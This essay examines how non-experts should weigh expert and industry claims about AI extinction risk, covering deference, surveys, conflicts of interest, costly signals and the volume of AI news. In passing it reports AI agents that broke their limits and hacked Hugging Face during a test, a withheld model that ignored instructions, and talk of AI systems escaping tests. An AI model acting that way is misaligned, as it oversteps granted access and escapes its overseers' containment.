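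A second opinion adds evidence only if the person giving it had some chance of catching an error in the first. He may have run his own experiment, or looked for objections to the first expert's reasons and found that they failed. Many real cases fall between independent checking and pure copying. Suppose the second speaker repeats the first half the time and investigates for himself the other half. With the numbers above, his agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.4, and the two speakers together should move the listener to about 32%, compared with 50% if they were fully independent.

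Hubinger, Marks and Benton all backed at least part of Coxon's account. Each can draw on his own conversations about what people at Anthropic believe, so three confirmations are considerably better than one on that question. Their agreement should count for less on whether superintelligence would kill everyone, because they work for the same company and have probably read many of the same arguments. Skeptics can overcount in the same way if they treat ten columnists as separate sources when all ten dismiss superintelligence because they have read Cal Newport.

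Goldman doesn't think novices can assume that experts form their views independently, because people in the same field usually influence one another or follow the same leading figures. If nearly all experts agree and are at least somewhat independent of one another, a novice can reasonably side with them. If the split is more even, the smaller group may deserve more weight because its members are more reliable or think more independently. Goldman says he wouldn't favor creationists over evolutionary scientists even if there were more creationists.

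### Gregory Lewis on averaging

Gregory Lewis, who has worked on catastrophic biological risks, would have people defer even more. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues that people should give their own opinion no more weight than that of anyone else who is equally well placed to judge. Lewis imagines Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at recognizing trees and have told each other all their reasons. Adam is still 80% sure that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice only 40%. An outsider who knew nothing else would settle on the average, 60%, and over thousands of trees, averaging would give smaller errors than favoring either of them. Lewis concludes that Adam and Beatrice should settle on 60% too.

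Lewis argues that averaging still uses what Adam knows about the leaves, because he already used it to reach 80%, and that moving back toward his own view afterwards would count it twice. Averaging also helps more as the group grows. If people's errors are independent, the average of ten people's estimates typically has about a third of one person's error, and the average of a hundred has about a tenth.

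Lewis thinks a layperson should give her own view almost no weight against an expert's. He compares relying on her own view to reading a sundial when there is an atomic clock in the room. This is screening off in reverse, because once she has the expert's opinion, her own reading of the evidence adds nothing.

A reader who has studied AI risk for three months may come to agree with Newport. Experts were divided before she started, and they would be just as divided if a stranger with three months of study joined Newport's side. On Lewis's argument, her own agreement should count for no more than the stranger's. She might reply that researchers at the labs believe their own hype. Lewis would ask, "How are you better?" Biased experts may still know far more than she does, and she may be biased too. He would ask the same of a worried reader who thinks the skeptics are in denial.

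Lewis admits that his rule seems to undermine itself. Few philosophers accept it, so a modest person should apparently defer to them and be less modest. He answers that many theories of belief have similar trouble when applied to themselves, and he makes an exception, which he calls inelegant, for modesty about modesty. Daoust, in *Should Agents Be Immodest?*, notes that many philosophers go further and think rational people must regard their own standards as among the most reliable available to them, because otherwise they would be distrusting themselves in an incoherent way. Daoust thinks modesty is permissible when people with limited abilities work together, as on a jury.

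A more practical problem is deciding who the experts are. Lewis gives the example of someone in the early 1940s who wants to know whether a vastly more powerful bomb is possible. Specialists in explosives would generally have said no, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. To choose between them, the person needs to know that the question is about physics, which already takes some understanding of the subject. AI has the same problem. Machine learning researchers know how models work, and professional forecasters have practice with probabilities. Safety researchers have thought most about what could go wrong, but they may have chosen their field because they were already worried.

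Lewis has a similar problem with religion. Most people believe in God, and so do most philosophers of religion, but he puts the probability that God exists at only 0.1. He largely discounts the general public because people don't form the belief independently, and the philosophers of religion because believers are more likely to enter that field. Both corrections seem reasonable, but he can't make them just by counting opinions. He accepts that deciding whose opinions to discount comes close to judging the question itself.

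Deference can also harm the group. A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* describes unpublished simulations in which people guess a cow's weight one after another, and each mixes their own estimate with the average so far. The more they defer, the more slowly the crowd's estimate approaches the true weight, probably because early errors carry over into later guesses.

Lewis suggests that people keep two estimates, one based on the evidence as they see it and one that also takes everyone else's beliefs into account. They should usually publish the first and act on the second. Anyone who hears a person's p(doom) should therefore ask which of the two it is. If Hubinger had already averaged in his colleagues' estimates, anyone who averaged his figure with theirs would count theirs twice.

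### Open letters

An open letter seems like a quick way to learn what experts think. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Amodei were among its many signers.

The signatures show that prominent researchers and executives took the risk seriously enough to say so publicly, which rebuts the claim that only cranks worry about extinction. But the statement they signed doesn't give a probability, so someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both sign it. People have often seen who else is signing a letter like this before they sign, and some may have joined because they trust Hinton, in which case their signatures would add little to his. Readers also can't see who refused to sign or never heard about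 the letter. A thousand signatures would be stronger evidence of agreement if the organizers had asked 1,200 people than if they had asked 50,000.

A letter from researchers who say the danger is exaggerated would have the same weaknesses. On either letter, one well-known signer who usually avoids public statements may tell the reader more than hundreds who sign everything, for the same reason that the speaker who seldom warns has the highest ratio in the table.

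### Expert surveys

Surveys improve on open letters because their organizers choose whom to ask and can report how many people didn't answer. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Half of them gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

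The organizers had invited about 20,000 people, and roughly 14% took part. The share of all invitees who would answer 5% or more could therefore be anywhere from about 7%, if everyone who didn't respond would have answered less than 5%, to about 93%, if they all would have answered 5% or more. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone can't show where in that range the true share falls.

Some of the people who didn't take the survey have explained why. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined. He objected that many of them came from a "doomer" perspective and that respondents had to assume, for some of them, that machines would eventually outperform people at every task. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't answer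 such emails from strangers. She suspects that the survey attracted junior people and people keen to be heard, and she criticizes AI Impacts for leaving out the main conferences on AI ethics. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher, took part but regretted it because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction.

Critics also point out that AI Impacts has received money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity. Katja Grace, who leads its research, replies that she has written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think. The funding is a good reason to read the questions carefully, but it can't show that the respondents were insincere. Dietterich makes the more serious criticism that most respondents probably hadn't done a careful risk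 analysis. If so, r is low for each of them, and a large sample doesn't make up for that because many have read the same arguments.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked a very different question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had published AI-related papers to take a survey, and they analyzed 4,260 responses, about 4% of the number invited. Only 3% of researchers named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and job losses. In a separate question, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

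This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts result, even though it sounds reassuring. A researcher may give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. The survey also put worries about alignment and control in a separate category, which 4% of researchers named. The answers are more than two years old, so they don't reflect anything researchers learned from the Hugging Face break-in.

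O'Donovan and colleagues believe that public debate amplifies a few technology leaders and prominent scientists, while the public hears relatively little from the people who do most of the research. They offer this as background, and their survey of researchers' opinions can't measure who gets media attention. But if they are right, a layperson who trusts the names she hears most often is counting the same few sources many times. That could make her too alarmed or too hopeful, depending on whether she mostly hears from Hinton or from a chief executive with a product to sell.

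To get more considered answers, Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a Delphi study in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Over three rounds, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk. The panel estimated that if companies and governments carried on as they were, 18 of the 24 would each have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons development. The panel put five of the risks above 10% even if people took practical steps to reduce them.

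Those figures are high, but a catastrophe in this study could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, both of which fall far short of extinction. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as averages of the experts' beliefs, not measured frequencies. They also warn that small changes in the definitions could move some risks across the 10% line.

The Delphi method makes independence harder to judge. Anonymity helps by keeping panelists from deferring to famous names. Reading other people's reasons can also help a panelist catch a mistake, and then her agreement adds some evidence under Goldman's test. But if she moves toward the average just because it is the average, she is repeating the others. By the final round, a reader can't treat the panel as 272 separate opinions. The opinions panelists gave before seeing anyone else's would be better evidence of how many had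 reached the same view independently.

None of the three surveys gives a layperson good reason to feel sure that AI will kill everyone, or that it can't. Lewis's rule is to have little confidence in any answer when experts don't agree. A reader who follows it would have less confidence in either Hubinger's figure or a critic's estimate of zero than the person who gave it does.

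## The case for discounting speakers with something to gain

Goldman treats a speaker's interests as one of five clues, and people who hold the third position put that clue first. In Dagens PS's *Domedagen är AI-branschens bästa säljargument*, a columnist calls *cui bono*, Latin for "who gains?", the only question that survives a hype cycle. The columnist applies it to Hubinger, whose employer was about to sell shares, and compares his figure of more than 10% with the target prices that stock analysts publish. In August 2025 a Swedish finance site picked the 44 shares with the most room to rise, and a year later none had reached its target. The columnist sees a precise number as a sales argument even when nobody can check it.

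People in the AI business can gain from frightening the public or from calming it, and their critics accuse them of both.

### What a company gains from a warning

Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, accepts that the risks can be real. But he argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilization. Anyone who believes AI could do that will also believe it can handle routine office work. He thinks the warnings help sell AI whether or not the speaker intends them to, so his argument doesn't require anyone to be lying.

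Some financial analysts agree. Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, quotes Mandeep Singh, who leads technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence. He reasons that if AI is that dangerous, companies and governments will have to buy it to defend themselves. He says all the attention is "what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow", the meetings at which a company pitches its shares before listing them.

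Other people with money in AI think the warnings are bad for business. Paul Kedrosky, an investor, told Peck that some investors fear the White House will respond by taking a stake in the company. Gavin Baker, another investor, said Amodei had helped fuel a backlash against data centers and should be a more positive advocate for his own industry, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026). Amodei replied that he talks about benefits as much as risks. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award in computer science with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, is one of Amodei's harshest critics, but he too called talk of AI killing everyone the worst marketing campaign imaginable, according to De Agostini's *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (2026).

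Anthropic's share sale doesn't settle whether its warnings about AI risk help or hurt the company. In November 2026 it raised a record $81.3 billion after pricing its shares above the range it had first set, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). The warnings clearly hadn't scared buyers away, but nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without them. The warnings may also have pleased investors while angering voters.

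### The charge of regulatory capture

*Regulatory capture* happens when leading companies shape the rules to suit themselves and keep rivals out. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that in October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him in May 2025 calling loss of control and mass unemployment "legitimate things to worry about", though he thought they were hyped beyond any evidence. By August 2026 he was attacking a proposed regulator supported by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, calling it a "DMV for AI" where companies would wait in line to have every new model tested.

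Rules can favor big companies because many compliance costs are about the same whatever a company's size. A $20 million testing bill would take 0.4% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, but all the revenue of a startup that brought in $20 million.

LeCun is most concerned about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. In November 2026 he wrote that Amodei had always been "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal", according to NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit*. Amodei had said in July of that year that Anthropic had never advocated banning such models. In 2023 he told the US Senate that a company can't monitor or withdraw a model once it has released it this way, but he also said that the open models of the time posed fairly limited risks. Readers can judge whether a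 proposed rule would shut out small rivals by reading the rule, which is easier than working out Amodei's motives.

LeCun has described Amodei's state of mind in several ways. In 2025 he suggested that Amodei was either dishonest or had a "huge superiority complex", according to The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split*. In the interview that De Agostini describes, he called Amodei deluded and crazy, and Perfil's *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo* reports that LeCun also called Amodei honest. Seven weeks later he accused Amodei of a scheme to stay in control. These are quite different charges, because a schemer, unlike an honest but deluded man, knows that he is exaggerating.

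The suspicion has supporters across politics. The journalist Garrison Lovely wrote in The Obsolete Newsletter that critics on the left made it popular, and that JD Vance and Ted Cruz had put forward versions of it by late 2024. In one version, companies talk about extinction to distract people from the harm their products already do. Fortune (2023) reported the worry that hype about superhuman machines was hindering safeguards for existing ones. When the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the one-sentence extinction statement that year, Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’* mocked them in its headline as "trying to find the guy who did this", since their own companies were building the technology.

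### What a company gains from reassurance

In September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, said there was a "0 per cent chance" of the world ending in 2030. In the same interview he said the industry should "go as fast as we can", and he has argued against new regulation, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says there’s ‘0% chance’ that world will end* (2026). A slowdown would reduce Nvidia's sales. Yet Huang questions the motives of executives who warn of doomsday, saying they "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", according to Hong's *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (2026). He had been gentler in March, when he said "warning is good, scaring is less good", according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia’s Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026).

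Companies also reassure people about AI to avoid regulation. Lovely retells a story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, in which Mark Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to stop calling AI dangerous. According to Metz, Zuckerberg didn't want policymakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world with AI. LeCun, who worked for Zuckerberg, was among the researchers he brought.

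In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) compares AI companies to tobacco companies, which paid for decades of research that cast doubt on the harm from smoking. She quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who later said that a demand for scientific proof was "usually the first reaction of the guilty". She worries that AI companies do much of the research on AI safety and have become more secretive about the results. But she admits that the comparison has limits, because some AI executives warn people about AI, while tobacco executives didn't warn people about cigarettes.

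One cynical explanation for this, which Hiscott mentions, is that executives who stress the danger may be presenting themselves as the only people who can deal with it. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety whom Albergotti quotes, thinks Anthropic's staff are sincerely worried, but says that by building AI anyway the company makes the problem look solvable and gives everyone else permission to build it too. On this view, Anthropic gains more from saying that AI is dangerous but that the company can handle it than from the warning alone. A listener could then discount the reassurance heavily and the warning only a little.

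### How large the discount should be

The likelihood ratio used earlier for testimony can measure the discount. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is seriously dangerous. A researcher with nothing to gain would warn the public 80% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. Her warning has a ratio of 8 and should raise the listener's estimate to 47%. A seller who profits from fear would warn 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it weren't. His warning has a ratio of 1.5 and should raise the estimate to 14%.

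The table adds three other cases. All the percentages are invented.

| What the listener hears | Chance of hearing it if the danger is real | Chance if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher with no stake warns | 80% | 10% | 8 | 47% |
| A seller who profits from fear warns | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% |
| A seller who profits from calm reassures | 80% | 95% | 0.84 | 9% |
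| A seller who profits from calm warns | 20% | 5% | 4 | 31% |
| A seller who hides real dangers and boasts of imaginary ones warns | 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 5% |

When a danger is real, a seller who profits from fear is more likely than a researcher to warn of it. But his warning is weaker evidence than the researcher's because he also warns so often when there is no danger. It still leaves a listener slightly more worried. Reassurance from a chip company similarly deserves a little weight, and a listener who put the chance of danger at 10% would lower her estimate to about 9%.

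Testimony is stronger when it goes against the speaker's interest. If the chip company warned people about its own customers' products, the listener should take that much more seriously than its usual reassurance. So it matters whether fear helps sell AI. If Singh is right that it does, Amodei's warnings appear to serve his interest, but if Baker is right that sellers profit from calm instead, they appear to go against it.

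A warning should make the listener *less* worried only if the speaker is more likely to give it when there is no danger than when there is. That could happen if a company whose model was out of control kept quiet for fear of lawsuits and regulators, while a company with a harmless model felt safe boasting about how frightening it was. But a critic who thinks an AI company behaves like this needs evidence that it has both hidden real dangers and exaggerated others.

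Sincerity alone doesn't make a claim more informative, since someone who honestly expects catastrophe may announce it whatever the evidence. LeCun's charge of delusion is therefore as serious as his charge of scheming. The charge of delusion would apply equally to an optimist who has decided in advance that nothing can go wrong.

### Lovely's comparison of technology executives

In December 2024 Lovely tried to test the idea that fear of extinction serves the technology industry. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then technology firms that had benefited from the AI boom. He reasoned that if fear was good for business, their leaders should have been spreading it.

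Most of the people then running very large technology companies were playing down the danger from AI. Musk was the only one who had explicitly called it a threat to human existence. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving soon. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped, and Zuckerberg had described fear of an AI takeover as closer to hysterical than valid. Huang told the *New Yorker* that AI was no different from a microwave oven. When an interviewer asked Tim Cook of Apple about extinction, he called for regulation but didn't answer the question.

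Lovely also found that people who had warned about the dangers of AI said less about them as their companies grew. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and later that year he helped found OpenAI. By November 2023 he was saying he didn't think people would go extinct, and an essay he published in September 2024 didn't mention extinction. Amodei, whom Lovely considers more worried than any of the others except Musk, published a long essay that October on how good life with AI could be. Lovely attributes the change to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators. He notes that Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed binding safety rules.

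The comparison is good evidence against an industry-wide conspiracy but weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic, because companies can have different interests. In 2015, Microsoft had a huge software business to protect, while OpenAI had no product and needed money and engineers. One commenter argued that Altman's record fits someone who hyped the risk of extinction to win support and dropped the subject once safety got in the way of profit. Lovely largely agreed that this might have happened, though he guessed that Altman had meant what he said in 2015. He added that the companies no longer needed fear to attract investors. On Lovely's site, Obsolete, a reader suggested that executives' views follow their business strategies. A company that gives its models away has reason to call them harmless, and one that sells access to closed models has reason to call the free ones dangerous.

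An employee at one of the leading AI companies also told Lovely privately that the founders' concern was usually genuine, and Lovely's own reporting had left him with the same impression. Albergotti, drawing on years of sorting through what he calls corporate BS, concluded that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking it". Both reporters were in a position to judge honesty, so their views count against the scheming charge, but they have almost no bearing on whether Amodei is mistaken.

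### The same executives in 2026

Lovely's pattern did not last. Amodei's and Altman's companies grew far larger between 2024 and 2026, but both men became more outspoken about danger. In July Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On September 12 Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Hindustan Times' *‘0 per cent chance’* reports that Altman and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, endorsed the argument.

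If Altman's alarm in 2015, his optimism in 2023 and his later return to alarm all count as proof of greed, nothing he could have said would count against the theory that he exploits fear for gain. Its supporters can explain the return to alarm by saying that OpenAI was planning to sell shares. A better version of the theory would make a prediction, for instance that his warnings will stop again once the shares are sold.

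His and Amodei's conduct fits more than one explanation as well. Anthropic plans to spend $518 billion on data centers and chips in the coming years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Amodei and his six co-founders together held stakes worth nearly $150 billion at the price in the November share sale, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). A cynic will conclude that Amodei doesn't want to slow down, and may suspect that a slowdown for everyone would suit whichever company was ahead when it began. But Axios describes the labs as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would prefer that they all slow down but would lose out by slowing down alone. A sincere executive in that position might act just as an insincere one would, and go on building while asking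 governments to stop everyone at once.

Zuckerberg and Huang have changed less, and their positions still suit their companies. Zuckerberg argued in the *Wall Street Journal* in July that the real question is who gets to use superintelligence, not whether it will arrive. SmarterX notes that Meta had not volunteered its models for evaluation. Huang's interests are more complicated than they look, because Nvidia invested in Anthropic when it went public. If fear of AI sold AI, Nvidia would profit from both its Anthropic shares and its chip sales. Huang's irritation at the warnings suggests that he doesn't think they help sales, or that he fears regulation more than he values the publicity.

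### Costly signals

It is easy to say something insincere, so a skeptical listener may prefer to look for a *costly signal*, a sacrifice that a speaker would be unlikely to make unless the message were sincere. Suppose an employee would lose $2 million in shares by quitting an AI company to warn the public. If he only wants fame, and the fame is worth $500,000 to him, he will stay. If he really thinks he is helping to build something that could kill everyone, he may well quit. His resignation is then good evidence that he means what he says. But if a book deal and speaking fees would bring in $3 million, he would quit even if he only wanted fame, so the listener could no longer infer his sincerity from the resignation.

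The earlier ratios show how much such a signal can change a listener's estimate. If she can't tell whether an employee who warns of danger is like the researcher with no stake or like the seller who profits from fear, and thinks the two equally likely, his warning should raise her estimate of the probability of danger from 10% to 21%. If he then gives up his shares, which 20% of sincere people and 1% of insincere ones would do, she should be about 95% sure that he is sincere, and his warning should raise her estimate to about 42%. Certainty that he is sincere would raise it only to 47%, because the sacrifice can remove the discount for self-interest but can't make him a better judge of AI than an honest researcher.

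Coxon left Anthropic shortly before any of his shares vested, a real sacrifice at a company whose listing was about to create thousands of millionaires, at least on paper. The TechCrunch editor Anthony Ha thinks this sets him apart from executives who talk about risk and stay, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026). Skeptics look at what he gained. The Dagens PS columnist found the post's success so suspicious that it might as well have carried sponsors' logos, but offered no evidence of sponsorship. In *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, a column hostile to Anthropic, Wilcox (2026) says that a communications firm called DEY was seeking interviews for Coxon. Someone might use a publicist to become famous or to make sure as many people as possible heard a warning.

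People also give up less by resigning late in their careers. When Hinton left Google in 2023 and began to speak about the dangers of AI, Margaret Mitchell, who had helped lead Google's AI ethics team, was upset that he hadn't spoken out during his decade there.

**Withheld releases.** In September 2026 OpenAI held back a new model after it did badly in safety evaluations, the Los Angeles Times reports. Altman had also signaled that the company wouldn't go ahead with its share listing while safety risks were mounting. Both decisions cost money if the delay is long. A skeptic would say that any sensible company would hold back a model that ignores its instructions, because it is a poor product and could bring lawsuits. Announcing the decision also makes the model sound impressive. The Khaleej Times reports that OpenAI is now considering listing in 2027, and it may be waiting for a better market.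 These decisions would be stronger evidence of concern about safety if the company kept the model back after rivals had released similar ones, and if outsiders could see the test results.

Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work during a sample week in July 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Its draft prospectus called safety work resource-intensive but gave no figure for what it spends. Computing power is expensive, so 6% is more than a token amount, but the other 94% went to other research, and one week may not be typical. Customers also want a model that does as they ask, so some of this work would pay for itself even if nobody at Anthropic feared extinction.

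Anthropic spent 93 of the 335 pages in its public filing on risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The warning is weak evidence of how likely the company's managers think extinction is, even though it seems strange to warn investors of such a risk if it isn't real. The law requires companies to disclose risks, and Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, told CBS News that they commonly list a great many. Leaving a risk out could expose a company to lawsuits, and mentioning it does little harm, so a lawyer would probably include extinction whether the managers put the chance at 1% or at 30%. The length of the risk section is more unusual. SpaceX, which also develops AI, used 38 pages for its risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors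 include blowback from runaway AI*.

A *statement against interest*, which the speaker would rather not make, works in a similar way. One example is OpenAI's admission that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, though people disagree about how much it hurt the company. Kirsten Korosec of TechCrunch thinks that stories of models breaking their limits can also show off the models' abilities. Her colleague Sean O'Kane replies that the recent cases look too messy to be planned publicity and suggest that companies haven't mastered their own models. LeCun's account is even more embarrassing for OpenAI, because he says that the agents did what the company had asked them to do and that the test environment meant to contain them had many security holes.

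LeCun has made statements against interest himself. While he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he advised students not to work on large language models, although Meta was developing its own. That advice deserved more weight than his reassurances about extinction, which suited his employer. He left Meta in late 2025 and now chairs AMI Labs, a startup building an alternative to language models. It has raised $1.03 billion from investors including Nvidia and Bezos, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026). When he calls language models a dead end now, he is also promoting his company. But he held that view before he had a company to promote, so his new interest can't have led him to it.

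A company could also back up its reassurances by taking a risk. If it calls its models safe, it could let hostile outsiders test them and publish whatever they found. The results would hurt the company much more if its claim was false than if it was true. Meta's reassurances would be more credible if it had volunteered for such tests.

### Who pays the commentators

Many people who talk about AI own no shares in an AI company but depend on someone who has a view about AI. Hiscott cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities, which found that 88% of the AI faculty, and 97% of those working on ethics, had at some point taken money from large technology companies or worked for them. Relying on professors instead of people in the industry may therefore not fully remove the industry's influence.

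Safety advocates have rich backers too. Wilcox points out that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, helps fund the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism through his philanthropy. According to Wilcox, the center makes grants of $50,000 to more than $500,000 and has placed fellows at the *Guardian* and *Fast Company*. LeCun points out that Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, a foundation sympathetic to effective altruism. Perfil reports that Amodei denies being part of that movement.

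The professors and the journalists may still believe what they say. Funders often look for people who already agree with them. A foundation concerned about extinction may hire a researcher who has worried about it for years, and a technology company may hire one who never has. The money can affect the public without changing either researcher's mind, because it determines which of them can afford to write full time. A listener who hears ten experts agree, whether they are worried or optimistic, should therefore ask whether one donor pays for eight of them. If so, their number partly reflects the donor's budget, even if each expert is honest.

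Payment is a stronger reason to discount a speaker when the payer also decides what the speaker says. If a company pays an online creator to tell viewers that AI is safe, the creator is no more informative than a publicist who endorses every claim. The same is true of a creator who reads out a safety group's warning for a fee.

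## Whether the volume of AI news hides what matters

A claim has to catch people's attention before they can check the argument, choose an expert or ask who gains. There are now far more stories about AI than anyone can read, and people disagree about whether this helps. One side thinks the volume buries important evidence. A report of an AI system escaping a test might appear between stories about a chatbot's new voice and a billionaire's prediction, and a reader with ten minutes might pick the one with a name she knows. If so, she needs somebody to filter the news for her, which is a reason for deference. The other side thinks more coverage gives people more chances to learn. A reader who misses the first report of an incident may see the tenth, and a newsroom with five AI reporters can check claims that a newsroom with none would copy from a press release.

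A story matters here if it would change how dangerous a well-informed reader thinks AI is, whether it makes her more worried or less. A careful test in which a feared failure doesn't happen matters too, and is probably easier to miss.

### How much AI news there is

Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, searched 387,051 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 for those with at least one term for AI and one for risk. Their share of the *Journal*'s articles rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, especially sharply after 2022. If the *Journal* published as many articles in 2025 as in an average year of that decade, 7.70% comes to about eight a day. An article can qualify by mentioning both subjects in passing, so some of these may contain very little about the dangers of AI.

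Shen also used a statistical model to find recurring themes in these articles, and matched them to seven kinds of risk listed in the MIT AI Risk Repository. Four kinds were prominent enough to track daily: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious misuse, and social and environmental harm. Failures of AI systems themselves, the kind closest to what Coxon warned about, were not prominent enough to track. The *Journal* may still have covered them, because the model finds only themes that recur in similar words. But AI-risk coverage grew about twenty-five-fold as a share of the paper without this subject becoming a separate theme, which is some evidence for the pessimists.

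Other collections are much larger. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents, draws partly on a commercial archive of Chinese news with 2.98 million negative articles related to AI from October 2023 to December 2025, or about 3,600 a day. The number of events is presumably far smaller, since many outlets can report the same one. The researchers also had to separate reports of incidents from general discussion of risk.

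*The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, a study of 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, found that coverage peaked in October and January and gradually declined by the middle of 2025. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reported incidents into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage, while others come and go or shrink. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) finds that coverage of every risk category except privacy and security differs by country. So two people who both read plenty of AI news may learn about different dangers.

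### The tone of the coverage and the people in it

If most AI stories were alarming, or most were cheerful, a result that pointed the other way might be hard to find. Researchers who have measured that tone get very different answers, largely because they count different things.

The media-monitoring company Carma, which sells this kind of analysis, reports in *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* that it examined 12,000 articles from 500 outlets in 37 markets, all from 2025, and rated 57% of them positive. For Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026), people read and coded 498 articles about AI in Danish companies. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) had two language models rate articles from 12 English-language news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East.

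| Study | Material | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carma | Articles worldwide, 2025 | 57% | not given | not given |
| *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* | Headlines, August 2024 to July 2025 | 18% | 77% | 5% |
| Constructive Institute | Danish articles on AI in companies, 2025 | 47% | 32% | 21% |
| Piper and Pearman | North American articles on AI, January 2022 to September 2024 | not given | not given | 33% |

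Piper and Pearman found that AI articles were more often negative in North America than in the other three regions, where between 13% and 15% were negative. But North American AI articles were less often negative than articles from the same region that weren't mainly about AI, which had a 41% chance of being negative. North American AI articles were also more likely to carry a cautionary moral, by 15 percentage points, though the gap shrank to 5 points once the researchers allowed for the negative tone. Americans who find AI news frightening may be reacting to the way American newspapers write about most things.

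All these counts stop before the break-ins and resignations of 2026, so they can't show whether the tone has changed since. Tone is also a poor guide to importance, because a cheerful article about a new model may contain a worrying test result.

Carma's figures on people fit the pessimists' story better. Sam Altman had 33% of the coverage of AI leaders and Elon Musk 27%, while Dario Amodei had 4%. Among the leading groups of commentators, chief executives were the largest, at 43%. So readers keep meeting the same few presenters. But volume may not be the cause, since Altman and Musk might have dominated a much smaller number of stories just as thoroughly. Comparing their share on busy and quiet news days would help to test this.

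Who speaks in a news article about AI seems to affect its tone. *Disappointment or hype?*, a study of three leading American daily newspapers, found mostly cautious coverage that focused on everyday uses of AI. Articles were more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or vendors.

### Discernment and the base-rate problem

Suppose a reader goes through AI headlines and flags those that look important. *Signal detection theory*, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, partly from work on radar, separates two reasons she might flag the wrong ones. She may have poor *discernment*, meaning she can't tell the stories that matter from the rest. Or she may have a strong *response bias*, meaning she flags too readily or too sparingly, regardless of the story.

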